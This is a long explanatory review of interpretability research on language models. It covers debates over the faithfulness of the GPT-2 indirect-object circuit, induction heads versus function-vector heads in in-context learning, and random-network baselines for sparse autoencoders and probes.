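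Wang and colleagues also used their explanation to predict when the model would fail. If the model finds the answer by avoiding a repeated name, repeating both names should cause errors. When they added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" in the middle, the model gave the wrong name a higher probability 23 per cent of the time, up from 0.7 per cent. Mentioning John a third time instead gave an error rate of only 0.4 per cent, so the extra sentence alone was not the problem. This is good evidence that the model relies on detecting repetition, though other explanations based on repetition would predict the same errors.

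### A score that depends on the ablation

In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) measured the same circuit's faithfulness in other reasonable ways. For example, they used resample ablation, which replaces a component's output with its output on one other sentence instead of its average output over many. The faithfulness score changed with almost every choice they examined.

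| Change to the test | Effect on the faithfulness score |
|---|---|
| Resample ablation instead of mean ablation | Lower |
| Ablate connections between heads instead of whole heads | Much higher |
| Ablate at every word, not only where the circuit says a head is inactive | Lower |
| Average over more sentences in mean ablation | Higher |
| Use only sentences in which the repeated name comes first | Higher |
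| Calculate a percentage for each sentence, then average | Much higher |

The effect of resample ablation was statistically clear for whole heads but not for connections. Ablating connections at the specified words comes closest to testing the original hypothesis, because Wang's team described the circuit as a set of connections. That test gave a median score well over 100 per cent, so the circuit favoured "Mary" more strongly than the whole model did. A score above 100 implies that the circuit leaves out something that normally weakens the preference, so it is not better than a score of 100.

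A made-up example shows how much the last row of the table can matter. Suppose the model's logit differences on two sentences are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. Both average 2.5, so comparing the averages gives the circuit a score of 100 per cent. Calculated sentence by sentence, its scores are 75 and 200 per cent, which average 137.5 per cent.

The example also shows that a good average can hide large errors on individual sentences. For the real circuit, scores for the middle half of the sentences spanned as much as 50 percentage points, and a few sentences scored in the tens of thousands of per cent. Miller and colleagues conclude that the circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual sentences.

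The right kind of ablation depends on the purpose. Miller and colleagues recommend zero ablation if the circuit should include whatever makes the model produce a name at all, and mean ablation if it should include only what determines which name the model chooses. They illustrate the point with Tracr, a tool that compiles a program into a network's weights, so that researchers know the mechanism in advance. One connection in a Tracr network carries only the positions of the tokens, which are the same for every input. Zero ablation destroys this information and makes the connection look essential, while resample ablation replaces it with an identical copy and makes the connection look useless. Three automatic methods for finding circuits had seemed to make mistakes on such networks, but all three found the circuit perfectly once Miller's team defined the correct circuit with the same kind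 of ablation that the methods used.

The 87 per cent figure therefore depends on both the circuit and the method used to test it. A different test might also have led Wang's team to include different connections.

### Patching a direction that normally does nothing

Patching a whole head shows that the head carries some information but not how it represents it. Researchers therefore also patch single directions and leave the rest of the activity alone. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that such a patch can have exactly the predicted effect even when the model does not normally use that direction. (A subspace is a set of one or more directions.)

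An example with two neurons shows how. Suppose the first is 1 when Mary comes first in the sentence and −1 when John does, but no later part of the network uses it. Changing the second neuron would change the answer, but it is always 0.

| | First neuron | Second neuron | Effect on the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mary first | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| John first | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| John first, patched along the diagonal | 0 | 1 | 1 |

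Copying either neuron, or both, from the "Mary first" run into the "John first" run does not change the answer. Patching along the diagonal, the direction in which both neurons increase equally, sets the sum of the two neurons to its "Mary first" value of 1 and leaves their difference at its "John first" value of −1. The first neuron is then 0 and the second is 1. The second neuron is now active for the first time, and the answer changes.

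The patch works because the first neuron varies with the order of the names and the second can change the answer. A researcher who saw only the result would conclude that the diagonal represents the order of the names and that the network uses it to choose an answer. Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion.

Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 Small, in an MLP layer between the S-inhibition heads and the name movers. Wang's team had found no significant role for this layer. It has 3,072 neurons but passes on only 768 numbers, so at least three-quarters of the dimensions of its activity cannot affect anything later. Makelov and colleagues searched automatically for the direction that best changed the model's answer when they patched it between sentences with the names in opposite orders. They did the same in the residual stream, where they expected to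 find the real signal. They then removed the disconnected part of each direction, which for the residual stream meant the part that the name movers do not read.

| What the researchers patched | Fall in the logit difference | Answers that switched |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP layer | −8% | 0% |
| Best direction in the MLP layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
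| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Best direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Removing the part of the MLP direction that cannot influence the answer eliminated most of the direction's effect, and patching the whole layer slightly strengthened the model's original preference. The residual stream direction passed the same checks. Makelov and colleagues also replaced the MLP layer's weights with random numbers and could still find a direction with an even stronger effect, so finding one in the trained layer is weak evidence of what that layer had learned.

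Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, rejected the word "illusion". (This is not the Wu group that studied permutations.) Several of them had developed the search method that Makelov's team used. They pointed out that the test can condemn a direction that everyone agrees is genuine, and took their example from Makelov's own paper. It is a tiny network with three hidden neurons that copies its input x to its output:

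hidden neurons: (x, 0, x)

output = 0 × first + 2 × second + 1 × third

The third neuron clearly carries the signal. Patching it from a run with input 5 into a run with input 1 changes the output to 5. But the third neuron's direction also has a disconnected part, because raising the third neuron by 2 and lowering the second by 1 leaves the output unchanged. Without that part, the patch gives 1.8 instead of 5, so the third neuron would also be an illusion by Makelov's test.

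Wu and colleagues are right that losing most of the effect in this way does not prove that a direction is spurious. But in their example, patching all three neurons of the tiny network also changes the output to 5, while patching the whole MLP layer did not move the answer in the predicted direction at all. The layer may contain two signals that normally cancel, and patching one direction may separate them. Makelov and colleagues consider this unlikely because such pairs would have to exist in nearly every MLP layer between two components that communicate.

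Wu and colleagues also argue that a direction switching only 4 per cent of answers is the result of a failed search rather than a convincing illusion. Makelov and colleagues had anticipated this objection, arguing that several components usually share a signal, so one of them can matter without switching many answers by itself. The two groups agree more about the circuit than about what to call an illusion. When Wu's team repeated the search, they too found that the MLP layer carried hardly any information about the order of the names and that the residual stream carried a lot. They also found that no head in the layer with the strongest signal carried it alone. The two S-inhibition heads in that layer mattered most, but patching both switched less than 20 per cent of answers to the expected name.

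### Stricter tests of six circuits

*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) applied three statistical tests to six published circuits. The equivalence test required the circuit and the whole model to be about equally likely to do better on a random example. The independence test required the model's performance to be statistically unrelated to the performance of what remained after removing the circuit. The minimality test required every connection in the circuit to matter more than most connections added at random.

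| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracr: reverse a sequence | Passed | Passed | Passed |
| Tracr: proportion of x's | Passed | Passed | Passed |
| Induction: continue a repeated pattern | Failed | Passed | Passed |
| Docstring: predict a variable name in code comments | Failed | Failed | Passed |
| Greater-than: compare numbers | Failed | Failed | Failed |
| Indirect object identification | Failed | Failed | Failed |

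The two hand-built Tracr circuits passed all three tests, which shows that a circuit can meet these standards when its explanation is known to be correct. All four circuits found in trained networks failed at least one test. The two that failed all three came from GPT-2 Small, while the induction and docstring circuits came from much smaller transformers.

These tests are demanding, and failing them does not make a circuit worthless. The name circuit was significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90 per cent of the model's connections, which would be very surprising if Wang's team had picked the wrong heads. But the researchers could remove about 20 per cent of the name circuit's connections, and about half of the greater-than circuit's, without reducing the faithfulness of either.

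They also found a problem with judging a circuit by the damage its removal causes. With resample ablation, removing the name circuit did more damage than removing the entire model. This can't be a sensible measure of the circuit's importance, since the circuit is only part of the model. The researchers attribute the result to peculiarities of the test sentences.

### Other models, prompts and languages

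*Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) found all the same kinds of heads in a larger model, GPT-2 Medium, with minor differences. It also found that part of the circuit copies an item from a list of candidates and is not specific to names or indirect objects, so the label "name mover" may be too narrow. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) traced features instead of heads in GPT-2 Small and found largely the same steps, so those steps are less likely to be a by-product of path patching.

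The details depend more on the prompt. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, traced what makes each head attend where it does, one sentence at a time. The circuits fell into distinct groups. The same heads received different information from group to group, and so identified the name in different ways. The groups depended mainly on the order of the names in GPT-2 Small, and on minor changes of wording in another small model, Pythia-160M. When the researchers gave models the task in four languages, the same components took part, but the signals between them often differed, though less between related languages. Averaging over many sentences, as was done to find the original circuit, can make several mechanisms look like one.

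*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) labelled heads by where they attend and found the labels moderately stable. When the researchers drew new inputs of the same kind, 77 to 87 per cent of heads kept the same label. This suggests the labels don't depend much on which inputs were sampled, but it is weaker evidence that they would hold for prompts of a different kind.

Wang and colleagues thought that the backup heads take over when the name movers fail, perhaps because GPT-2's training randomly switched off parts of the network. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, propose instead that heads that seem to take over were already acting against the signal before it was removed, and that their effect becomes visible only after the removal.

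To tell the two apart, the researchers varied the strength of a signal instead of simply removing it. If λ is 1 for the normal signal, 0 for no signal and −1 for the opposite one, their account predicts a straight line:

contribution to the answer = constant + γ × λ

A component with a negative γ contributes more as the signal weakens. If a component switched on only once the signal became weak enough, its contribution would stay flat and then rise. In four larger models judging whether statements were true, lines fitted to the results at three strengths predicted those at two others fairly well. In the name circuit, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach followed such a line, and all seven had a negative γ. If this is right, Wang's team identified real compensation but misunderstood how it arises, though the other three heads still need an explanation.

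### A stress test of head roles

Researchers often assign a role to an attention head because removing it damages a behaviour, they can read relevant information from its activity, and restoring that activity repairs the damage. In June 2026, Quirke tested whether heads that pass these checks also carry their supposed computation into a new prompt (*Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*).

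In one case, removing a set of five heads from the model Qwen2.5-7B damaged its ability to add and subtract times. Restoring the leading head's activity in the prompt repaired 82 per cent of the damage caused by removing that head. When Quirke then moved the head's activity from an addition prompt to a subtraction prompt, the addition answer became about 3.4 times as probable. But activity from a prompt that asked for the same operation as the target made the corresponding answer about 3.8 times as probable, so the head was carrying general context rather than an instruction to add.

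None of the heads Quirke tested in this way cleanly transferred a computation. The tests covered only about 8 of the 15 combinations of three models and five kinds of problem. The same method detected a known, transferable signal in an ambiguous prompt, but that signal could not override an explicit instruction either, so the failures may partly reflect the method's limits.

Quirke did not test the name circuit, and some claims about the circuit have better evidence than removal and repair. Wang's team moved position information between sentences and checked that changing the name alone had little effect, which is close to the kind of control that exposed the problem in Qwen. Makelov's residual stream direction switched three-quarters of the answers on names and templates that the search had not used. But in each of those patches, the two sentences differed only in the order of the names,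 so neither result shows that the signal would work in a very different context.

### Which claims stand

The basic outline, in which the circuit detects the repeated name, suppresses it and copies the other, has held up well. The best-supported link is the position signal that the S-inhibition heads send to the name movers, because Makelov's and Wu's teams both found it while disagreeing about much else. The evidence that the name movers copy names is also strong, since it comes from both their weights and ablation.

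The 87 per cent score holds only for one kind of ablation and one way of averaging, and the same may be true of the exact list of connections. Mechanistic Validity, a website that grades such claims, rates the circuit "causally suggestive" in its *Case Study*.

Wang and colleagues reported in the original paper that the 26 heads do not form a complete circuit. Later work showed that some of the connections are unnecessary and that the model does not use one fixed set of signals for every sentence format. The idea that the backup heads act only after a failure is now doubtful too. Most of these faults are omissions, but they would matter to anyone who wanted to control the model. If an engineer removed the three name movers to stop GPT-2 Small from completing these sentences, the model would still complete them almost as confidently as before.

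## Induction heads and learning from the prompt

A language model can pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt. Given "hot: cold, tall: short, early:", it will probably answer "late", although nobody has told it to give opposites. Researchers call this in-context learning. The model's weights don't change, so nothing it picks up from one prompt carries over to the next.

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) suggested that one kind of attention head might be the mechanism for most in-context learning. That would be a much bigger discovery than the name circuit in GPT-2 Small, which covers only one type of sentence, because in-context learning includes a huge range of tasks.

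### Find the earlier occurrence, then copy what followed

An induction head continues a sequence that has already appeared in the text. Suppose a story has mentioned "Mrs Dursley" and the model has just read "Mrs" again. In an earlier layer, a previous token head has added information to each word about the word before it, so "Dursley" carries the information that it followed "Mrs". The induction head uses this information to find "Dursley" and raises its score as the next word.

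Induction heads work on any sequence, including nonsense, so researchers identify them by showing the model a string of random tokens twice. During the repeat, an induction head attends to the token that followed the current token the first time and makes the model more likely to predict it.

The same procedure can also cause mistakes. Olsson and colleagues compared a model's predictions for the opening of the first Harry Potter book before and after its induction heads formed. The model got better at completing "the Dursleys" but worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed every earlier "Mrs".

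Literal copying would also fail on the list of opposites, because the words after the earlier colons were "cold" and "short", and neither is the opposite of "early". Olsson and colleagues therefore proposed that induction heads, or circuits much like them, can also find something similar earlier in the text and predict something similar to what came next.

### The evidence in 2022

Olsson and colleagues described their evidence for large models as "preliminary and indirect". They measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. The measure is the fall in the model's loss, or error score, between the two:

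token-loss difference = loss at token 50 − loss at token 500

In models with more than one layer, this difference rose abruptly early in training, from less than 0.15 to about 0.4. A difference of 0.4 means the right token is typically about 1.5 times as probable at position 500 as at position 50. Induction heads formed during the same short period. One-layer models developed neither, which makes sense because an induction head relies on a head in an earlier layer.

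The researchers then changed the design so that a single layer could match a word by what came before it. With this change, one-layer models learned from context, and deeper models began to do so earlier in training. In small attention-only models, removing the induction heads eliminated almost all of the token-loss difference.

| Evidence | Small models | Large models |
|---|---|---|
| Heads and in-context learning appear together | Correlational | Correlational |
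| Changing the design shifts both | Interventional | Interventional, but weak |
| Removing the heads reduces in-context learning | Causal | Not tested |
| The weights show how the heads copy | Direct, in attention-only models | Inferred from small models |
| Some of the heads also do more abstract tasks | Not tested | A few examples |

The abstract examples came from a model with 13 billion parameters. One of its induction heads helped translate between English, French and German. Another matched lines of text by category, such as a month followed by an animal, and directed about 65 per cent of its attention to the right places. These examples show that induction heads can do more than copy, but they don't show how much of the model's in-context learning depends on these heads.

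Olsson and colleagues also raised a rival explanation, that the abrupt change might occur when a model learns to combine heads from different layers, which would make induction heads and many other mechanisms possible at the same time. They also warned that other mechanisms might take over later in training. By 2025, however, many researchers regarded induction heads as the main cause of in-context learning.

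### Heads that carry a task

Todd, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, found a different, small set of attention heads that carry a compact representation of the task the examples demonstrate, such as "give the opposite". They called this representation a function vector. Adding it to the model's activity can make the model perform the task on a new word without any examples.

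In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared these function-vector heads with induction heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They gave every head two scores. For the induction score, they repeated a string of 50 random tokens and, during the repeat, measured each head's attention to the token that had followed the current one the first time.

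To compute a head's function-vector score, researchers record the head's average output on prompts that demonstrate a task. They then shuffle the answers in the examples, so that "hot" might come before "short", and insert the recorded average when the model runs on the shuffled prompts. The score is how much this raises the probability of the right answer.

The two sets of heads were mostly different. In seven models, the top 2 per cent of heads by each score did not overlap at all, and in the other five the overlap was 5 to 15 per cent. Yin and Steinhardt then removed between 1 and 20 per cent of each model's heads and tested it on 19 tasks, with ten examples in each prompt. Removing function-vector heads generally reduced accuracy more than removing induction heads, and the gap was wider in larger models. In the smallest model the two kinds of head mattered about equally.

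This comparison somewhat favours the function-vector heads, because researchers select them for their effect on answers to this kind of prompt but select induction heads for their behaviour on random tokens. Yin and Steinhardt reduced this bias by scoring heads on 26 tasks and testing the models on others. But a high function-vector score mainly shows that a head affects the answer, not how the model worked out the task.

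Researchers are already revising the function-vector account. *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (2026) reports that some function-vector heads push against the right answer, and that removing them improved accuracy in all six settings tested. A head that pushes against the right answer in one task can support it in another. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026) finds that function-vector heads are largely separate from the heads that represent a concept the same way across prompt formats.

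### Removing two kinds of head at once

Earlier experiments had found that removing induction heads harms performance on tasks with examples in the prompt. In one, by Crosbie and Shutova, removing them cut the benefit of the examples by up to about 32 per cent. Yin and Steinhardt found a similar effect at first, but they also noticed that heads with a high induction score tend to have a fairly high function-vector score, and vice versa. In most of their models, a typical function-vector head had a higher induction score than 90 to 95 per cent of all heads.

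In a model with 1,024 heads, the 2 per cent with the highest function-vector scores would be about 20 heads. If a researcher removes the roughly 100 heads with the highest induction scores, many of those 20 are likely to be among them, and the researcher may attribute all the damage to the loss of induction heads.

Yin and Steinhardt therefore repeated the experiment but left the top 2 per cent of function-vector heads in place. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads then reduced accuracy about as little as removing random heads. When they instead removed function-vector heads and kept the top induction heads, accuracy still fell substantially.

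### Two meanings of in-context learning

The results are quite different on the 2022 measure, the token-loss difference. Yin and Steinhardt found that, in models with more than 345 million parameters, removing induction heads reduced this difference more than removing function-vector heads did, although the gap narrowed in larger models. Both measures are called "in-context learning", but a head that matters a great deal for one can matter very little for the other.

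Şahin, Feucht and colleagues help to explain this in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025). In their training text, nearly a third of the tokens completed a two-token sequence that had already occurred in the same passage. A model that copies well will therefore do much better late in a text, where it has more to copy from. Olsson and colleagues used heads that copy to explain a measure that largely reflects copying. They were probably right about that measure, but their result is much weaker evidence about tasks such as giving opposites.

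In *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026) found the same split in three models of about 3 billion parameters. Function-vector heads mattered more for tasks with examples, and induction heads more for the token-loss difference. But models that reused layers, or that grew during training by duplicating them, relied on induction heads more than an ordinary model did, even for tasks with examples.

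### Training models to copy more

Barez and colleagues point out that removing heads from a finished model cannot show whether the formation of induction heads caused the model's ability to learn from the prompt. Researchers have to intervene during training to find that out.

Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, tried to encourage induction heads by mixing copying exercises into ordinary training text. In the main exercise, a string of 20 random tokens appeared twice. They compared models of three sizes trained this way with models trained only on ordinary text, using the same amount of computation for both. In the two smaller sizes, the exercises produced slightly more induction heads and made them appear in earlier layers, but the models did not get consistently better at learning from examples.

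The results for the largest models, with a billion parameters, are harder to interpret. The model trained only on ordinary text had 12 active induction heads, compared with 6 in the model also trained on the exercises, and did better on a set of simple tasks with examples. The exercises also replaced some ordinary text in training and left the models slightly worse at predicting such text, which could have hidden a benefit from any extra induction heads they produced.

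Sabry and Belz also removed the strongest induction heads from each layer and compared the damage to what happened when they removed the same number of randomly chosen heads. The table gives the change in the models' average score on the simple tasks.

| Parameters | Ordinary text: induction heads removed | Ordinary text: random heads removed | Copying exercises: induction heads removed | Copying exercises: random heads removed |
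|---|---|---|---|---|
| 130 million | −22.6% | +17.0% | −4.9% | +7.3% |
| 500 million | −14.6% | −4.2% | −10.3% | +3.8% |
| 1 billion | −19.5% | −4.0% | −14.5% | −2.6% |

Models that were trained to copy depended less on their strongest induction heads, perhaps because other heads could do the same job. The losses seem to contradict Yin and Steinhardt's findings, but Sabry and Belz did not exclude function-vector heads from removal, so removing those may have caused some of the losses. The 17 per cent improvement after removing random heads also suggests that the smallest model's results are noisy.

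Chen, Luo and Pan found better evidence for the original claim in *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026). They identified the training passages that contributed most to induction heads, many of them repetitive code or markup. Duplicating these passages made both the heads and the improvement in in-context learning appear sooner. Leaving them out delayed both, while adding or removing random passages had little effect. But the retrained models had at most 160 million parameters, and the researchers measured in-context learning with a version of the token-loss difference. Repetitive text might also teach a model to copy in other ways.

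### Training models to copy less

Yin and Steinhardt suggested that induction heads might be a stepping stone to function-vector heads. In the Pythia models, which have public snapshots from throughout training, induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000 and function-vector heads around step 16,000. Many of the eventual function-vector heads had high induction scores early on, which fell as their function-vector scores rose. They never saw a function-vector head turn into an induction head. Accuracy on tasks with examples in the prompt also began to rise when the induction heads appeared, long before the function-vector heads appeared.

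This fits the idea of a stepping stone, but a head may change roles without needing the first role to learn the second. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) followed three models of about a billion parameters and found that many heads, including some of the strongest, gain or lose the induction pattern during training, so it is not unusual for a head to stop copying.

Şahin and colleagues tested the idea by discouraging copying from the start of training. They trained a model with a billion parameters in the usual way, and another that got no credit for predicting a token it could have copied from earlier in the passage. They then gave both models 34 tasks that, like the list of opposites, require more than copying from the prompt.

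| | Ordinary training | Copying discouraged |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy at repeating random tokens, at step 5,000 | 93.7% | 13.3% |
| Heads whose induction score ever exceeded 80% | 12 of 128 | 1 of 128 |
| Accuracy on the 34 tasks | 20.6% | 19.5% |
| The same, with the right answer kept out of the examples | 15.1% | 22.1% |

The second model did about as well as the first on these tasks, and function-vector heads still formed and mattered. A control model that got no credit for predicting the same number of randomly chosen tokens copied almost as well as the ordinary one, so the drop in copying did not come from having fewer tokens to learn from.

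The last row shows that copying can help a model succeed on tasks with examples. If a task has only a few possible answers, such as "positive" and "negative", the right one often already appears in the examples. The ordinary model scored 64.6 per cent at judging whether a text was positive or negative, and the other model scored 17.4 per cent. When the right answer was kept out of the examples, the ordinary model's score fell to 2.7 per cent and the other model's rose to 36.8 per cent.

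This is the strongest evidence against the idea that function-vector heads need a prior burst of induction heads. It doesn't rule out a smaller role for induction heads, because some weak ones remained and both models did poorly on many of the tasks. Induction heads may still speed up the development of function-vector heads in ordinary training.

### A claim that was too broad

Olsson and colleagues were right about what induction heads do, and later work confirms that models rely on them to continue patterns. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), removing all the induction heads reduced two models to guessing on sequences of arbitrary tokens, while removing the same number of other heads had little effect. Other parts of the network also help. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) reports that in several small models, removing the layer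 of ordinary neurons next to the strongest induction head harmed copying at least as much as removing the head.

The suggestion that induction heads account for most in-context learning was too broad. It holds for small attention-only models and fits much of the evidence when in-context learning is measured by token-loss difference. But when it means learning a task from examples, other heads matter more in larger models. The researchers had noted both meanings and said that the mechanism might differ in large models. Much of the later error came from people who treated the hypothesis as an established result.

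A looser version of the claim may still be right. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) prompted the model Gemma-2 9B with sums in which every answer was one too high, such as 1 + 1 = 3, and the model continued the pattern. With its previous token heads removed, it went back almost entirely to ordinary addition. This suggests a circuit built like an induction head that carries forward an operation, "add one", instead of a word.

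If such circuits count as induction, induction might explain much of what models learn from examples. But the test with random tokens might not detect these circuits. Without some other test, almost any head that helps continue a pattern could count as evidence for the theory. Supporters would have to specify in advance which heads count, then show that removing them does more damage than removing the other function-vector heads.

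## Features found by sparse autoencoders, and the test on random networks

Attention heads, like single neurons, are often awkward units for explaining a network because one head can do several unrelated jobs. From 2023, many researchers instead looked for features using sparse autoencoders, which can find tens of thousands of them without being given a list of concepts. Many of these features receive sensible labels, but so do many found in networks with random weights. A sensible label is therefore weak evidence about what a network has learned.

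### Rebuilding activity from a few directions

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that researchers train on the activity of a larger one. Its first half, the encoder, turns the activity at one point in the larger network into a long list of strengths, one for each feature, and nearly all of them are zero. Its second half, the decoder, holds a direction for each feature. It multiplies each direction by its strength and adds up the results to make a copy of the original activity. In the basic version, training adjusts both halves to reduce this loss:

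loss = squared error of the copy + λ × sum of the strengths

The first term rewards an accurate copy, the second discourages using many features at once, and λ sets the balance between them. This is based on the idea that a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction, and that only a few concepts matter for any one piece of text.

Suppose the activity is two numbers, (3, 4), and λ is 0.1. The autoencoder has a "blue" direction, (1, 0), and a "square" direction, (0, 1). If it uses only "square", at strength 4, the copy is (0, 4). The squared error is 9 and the penalty is 0.4, so the loss is 9.4. Adding "blue" at strength 3 makes the copy exact, and the loss falls to 0.7.

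Training gives each feature a direction but no label, so researchers usually collect the passages that activate it most strongly and ask a language model what they have in common. To score the resulting label, they give it to a model and measure how well the model predicts which other passages activate the feature.

### The hope for a complete list of features

Sparse autoencoders attracted attention in 2023 because their features were easier to interpret than single neurons. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) also scored labels on randomly chosen passages, to check that the good results did not depend on picking the clearest examples. That year, Trenton Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic found features for DNA sequences and legal language in a small transformer. They conjectured that a large enough autoencoder might find a network's "true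 features".

In 2024 researchers applied the method to much larger models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet, where the Golden Gate Bridge feature was found. If the conjecture was right, they could hope for a complete list of basic units for building explanations, like the chemical elements. *Position* points out that the Anthropic papers of 2023 and 2024 did not state the assumptions such a list requires, such as that no feature divides into simpler ones.

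### Networks that have learned nothing

In 2018 Julius Adebayo and colleagues devised a check for saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly led a network to its answer. They replaced the network's weights with random numbers. If the maps had shown what the network had learned, they should have changed completely, but some methods still produced plausible maps. Those methods were probably picking out the edges of objects, which are in the image regardless of what the network has learned.

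A method's null baseline is the score it gives when there is nothing to find. Testing a cancer drug on cells that lack its supposed target provides a similar comparison.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied this check to sparse autoencoders in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and copies with random weights. They also included a control that should fail, in which a trained model received fresh random noise in place of each token, so the same word produced a different input each time it appeared.

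| Network | Label scores | Words that activate a typical feature |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | Well above chance | More varied in later layers |
| Random weights | Close to the trained network's, especially in large models | One or a few, even in later layers |
| Trained, with noise in place of words | Near chance | Many unrelated words |

In the largest model, the scores for trained and random networks overlapped. This can happen because a random network still does the same calculation each time it receives the word "small", so the resulting activity has something in common across passages. An autoencoder can find a direction for this shared activity, and a language model can describe the passages where it appears. Heap and colleagues' experiments with artificial data suggest that random layers preserve this kind of structure and may even strengthen it.

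One feature from a random network responded to "small", and its label correctly mentioned size. Another responded to the string of letters "Stark" in "Starkville", "Tony Stark" and the company name "Stark Raving Solutions". Its label made this sound like an abstract concept, describing nouns for people or organisations with authority over something.

Two earlier tests were more encouraging. Bricken's team found that label scores differed clearly between trained and random one-layer networks, and Adam Karvonen and colleagues found much more meaningful structure in trained chess networks than in random ones. Heap and colleagues also saw a larger gap in their smallest models. The label test therefore seems least useful for large language models, the ones people most want to understand.

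A method that scores highly on a random network can still be informative about a trained one. The label for "small" was right, though it revealed nothing about what the network had learned. Only the trained networks had accurately labeled features that responded to many different words, and an average score hides this difference. Heap and colleagues therefore say that autoencoders may capture much more from trained networks than from random ones, and that researchers need better measures to show it. *Measuring Semantic Abstractness of SAE Features via Nonlocality* (2026) adds that the usual checks, including experiments that amplify a feature, do not generally distinguish abstract features from those tied to single tokens.

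### The dead salmon

In 2009 Craig Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found places in its brain where activity seemed to follow the task. The analysis tested many places without correcting for the number of tests. If each of 10,000 places has a one in a thousand chance of a false alarm, about ten will appear active.

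Méloux and colleagues use "dead salmon" for any case where an analysis finds an explanation in a system known to contain no relevant mechanism. They cite examples involving saliency maps, sparse autoencoders, circuits, probes (simple classifiers trained to read information from a network's activity) and causal abstraction, which matches parts of a network to the steps of a simpler algorithm.

Correcting for the number of tests would have removed the false positives in the salmon study, but it does not rule out results that easily beat guessing yet are no better than those from a random network. Méloux and colleagues trained probes to tell favourable film reviews from unfavourable ones, using the activity of the language model BERT. Probes on every layer did much better than guessing, but the researchers could not distinguish the results on any layer from those for 100 copies of BERT with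 random weights. When the probes had to identify parts of speech, only BERT's middle layers beat the random copies.

A third experiment tested whether a small Pythia model represents where places are. A probe on the embeddings, the numbers that represent each token before the first layer, could explain about 45 per cent of the variation in latitude and longitude. Passing the embeddings through random layers reduced this to about 38 per cent. The probe did clearly better on the final layers of the trained model than on random layers. The layers had therefore learned something about geography in training, but much less than a comparison with guessing would suggest.

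The comparison gives a simple statistical test:

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well) ÷ (1 + number of random networks)

The p-value is the chance of a result at least this good if the trained network is no different from the random ones. If none of 20 random networks does as well as the trained one, p is 1/21, or about 0.048, just under the usual threshold of 0.05.

Méloux and colleagues call this a low bar and propose that researchers treat every explanation as an estimate. Researchers would state which questions an explanation should answer, which kinds of explanation they considered and how they measured errors. The best explanation is the one with the smallest average error. They would also report how much the result changes with different data or random starting values, and list all the best explanations if several fit equally well.

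Suppose a tiny network copies its input, 0 or 1, to two components, A and B, and outputs 1 if either is 1. A circuit containing only A, only B, or both reproduces the output perfectly. Preferring the simplest circuit doesn't identify the right one, because the circuits with only A and only B are equally simple. But if a researcher sets A to 1 when the input is 0, the output changes to 1, which the circuit with only B cannot explain. The same experiment on B rules out the circuit with only A.

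In a large network, nobody knows beforehand which experiments will distinguish between the candidate explanations. Méloux and colleagues exempt exploratory work from their proposal, which seems sensible, since researchers need to find hypotheses before they can test them. They argue that even people who believe a network has one true algorithm need evidence that singles out one explanation.

### Random autoencoders on a trained network

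Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, used a trained network but made part of the autoencoder random. In one version, the decoder's directions were random and never changed. In another, they could move only a limited distance from their random starting values. In a third, the encoder's weights were random, so chance largely determined which passages activated each feature.

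The table gives results for one layer of Google's Gemma-2-2B. The first measure is the share of the variation in the layer's activity that the autoencoder's copy captures. The second is how accurately the single best feature identifies a concept, such as whether a review is favourable. The third is whether changing features can make the model place Paris in Japan without altering other facts, such as that Parisians speak French.

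| Autoencoder | Activity captured | Identifying a concept | Editing a fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Directions kept near random values | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Random directions | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.56 |
| Random encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that their baselines match fully trained autoencoders. This conclusion is too strong, because for their headline figures they used whichever baseline did best on each measure. Guessing would score 0.5 at identifying a concept. An edit that changed nothing would also score about 0.5, because it would preserve everything it was supposed to preserve. Compared with an edit that changed nothing, completely random directions were hardly any use for editing facts.

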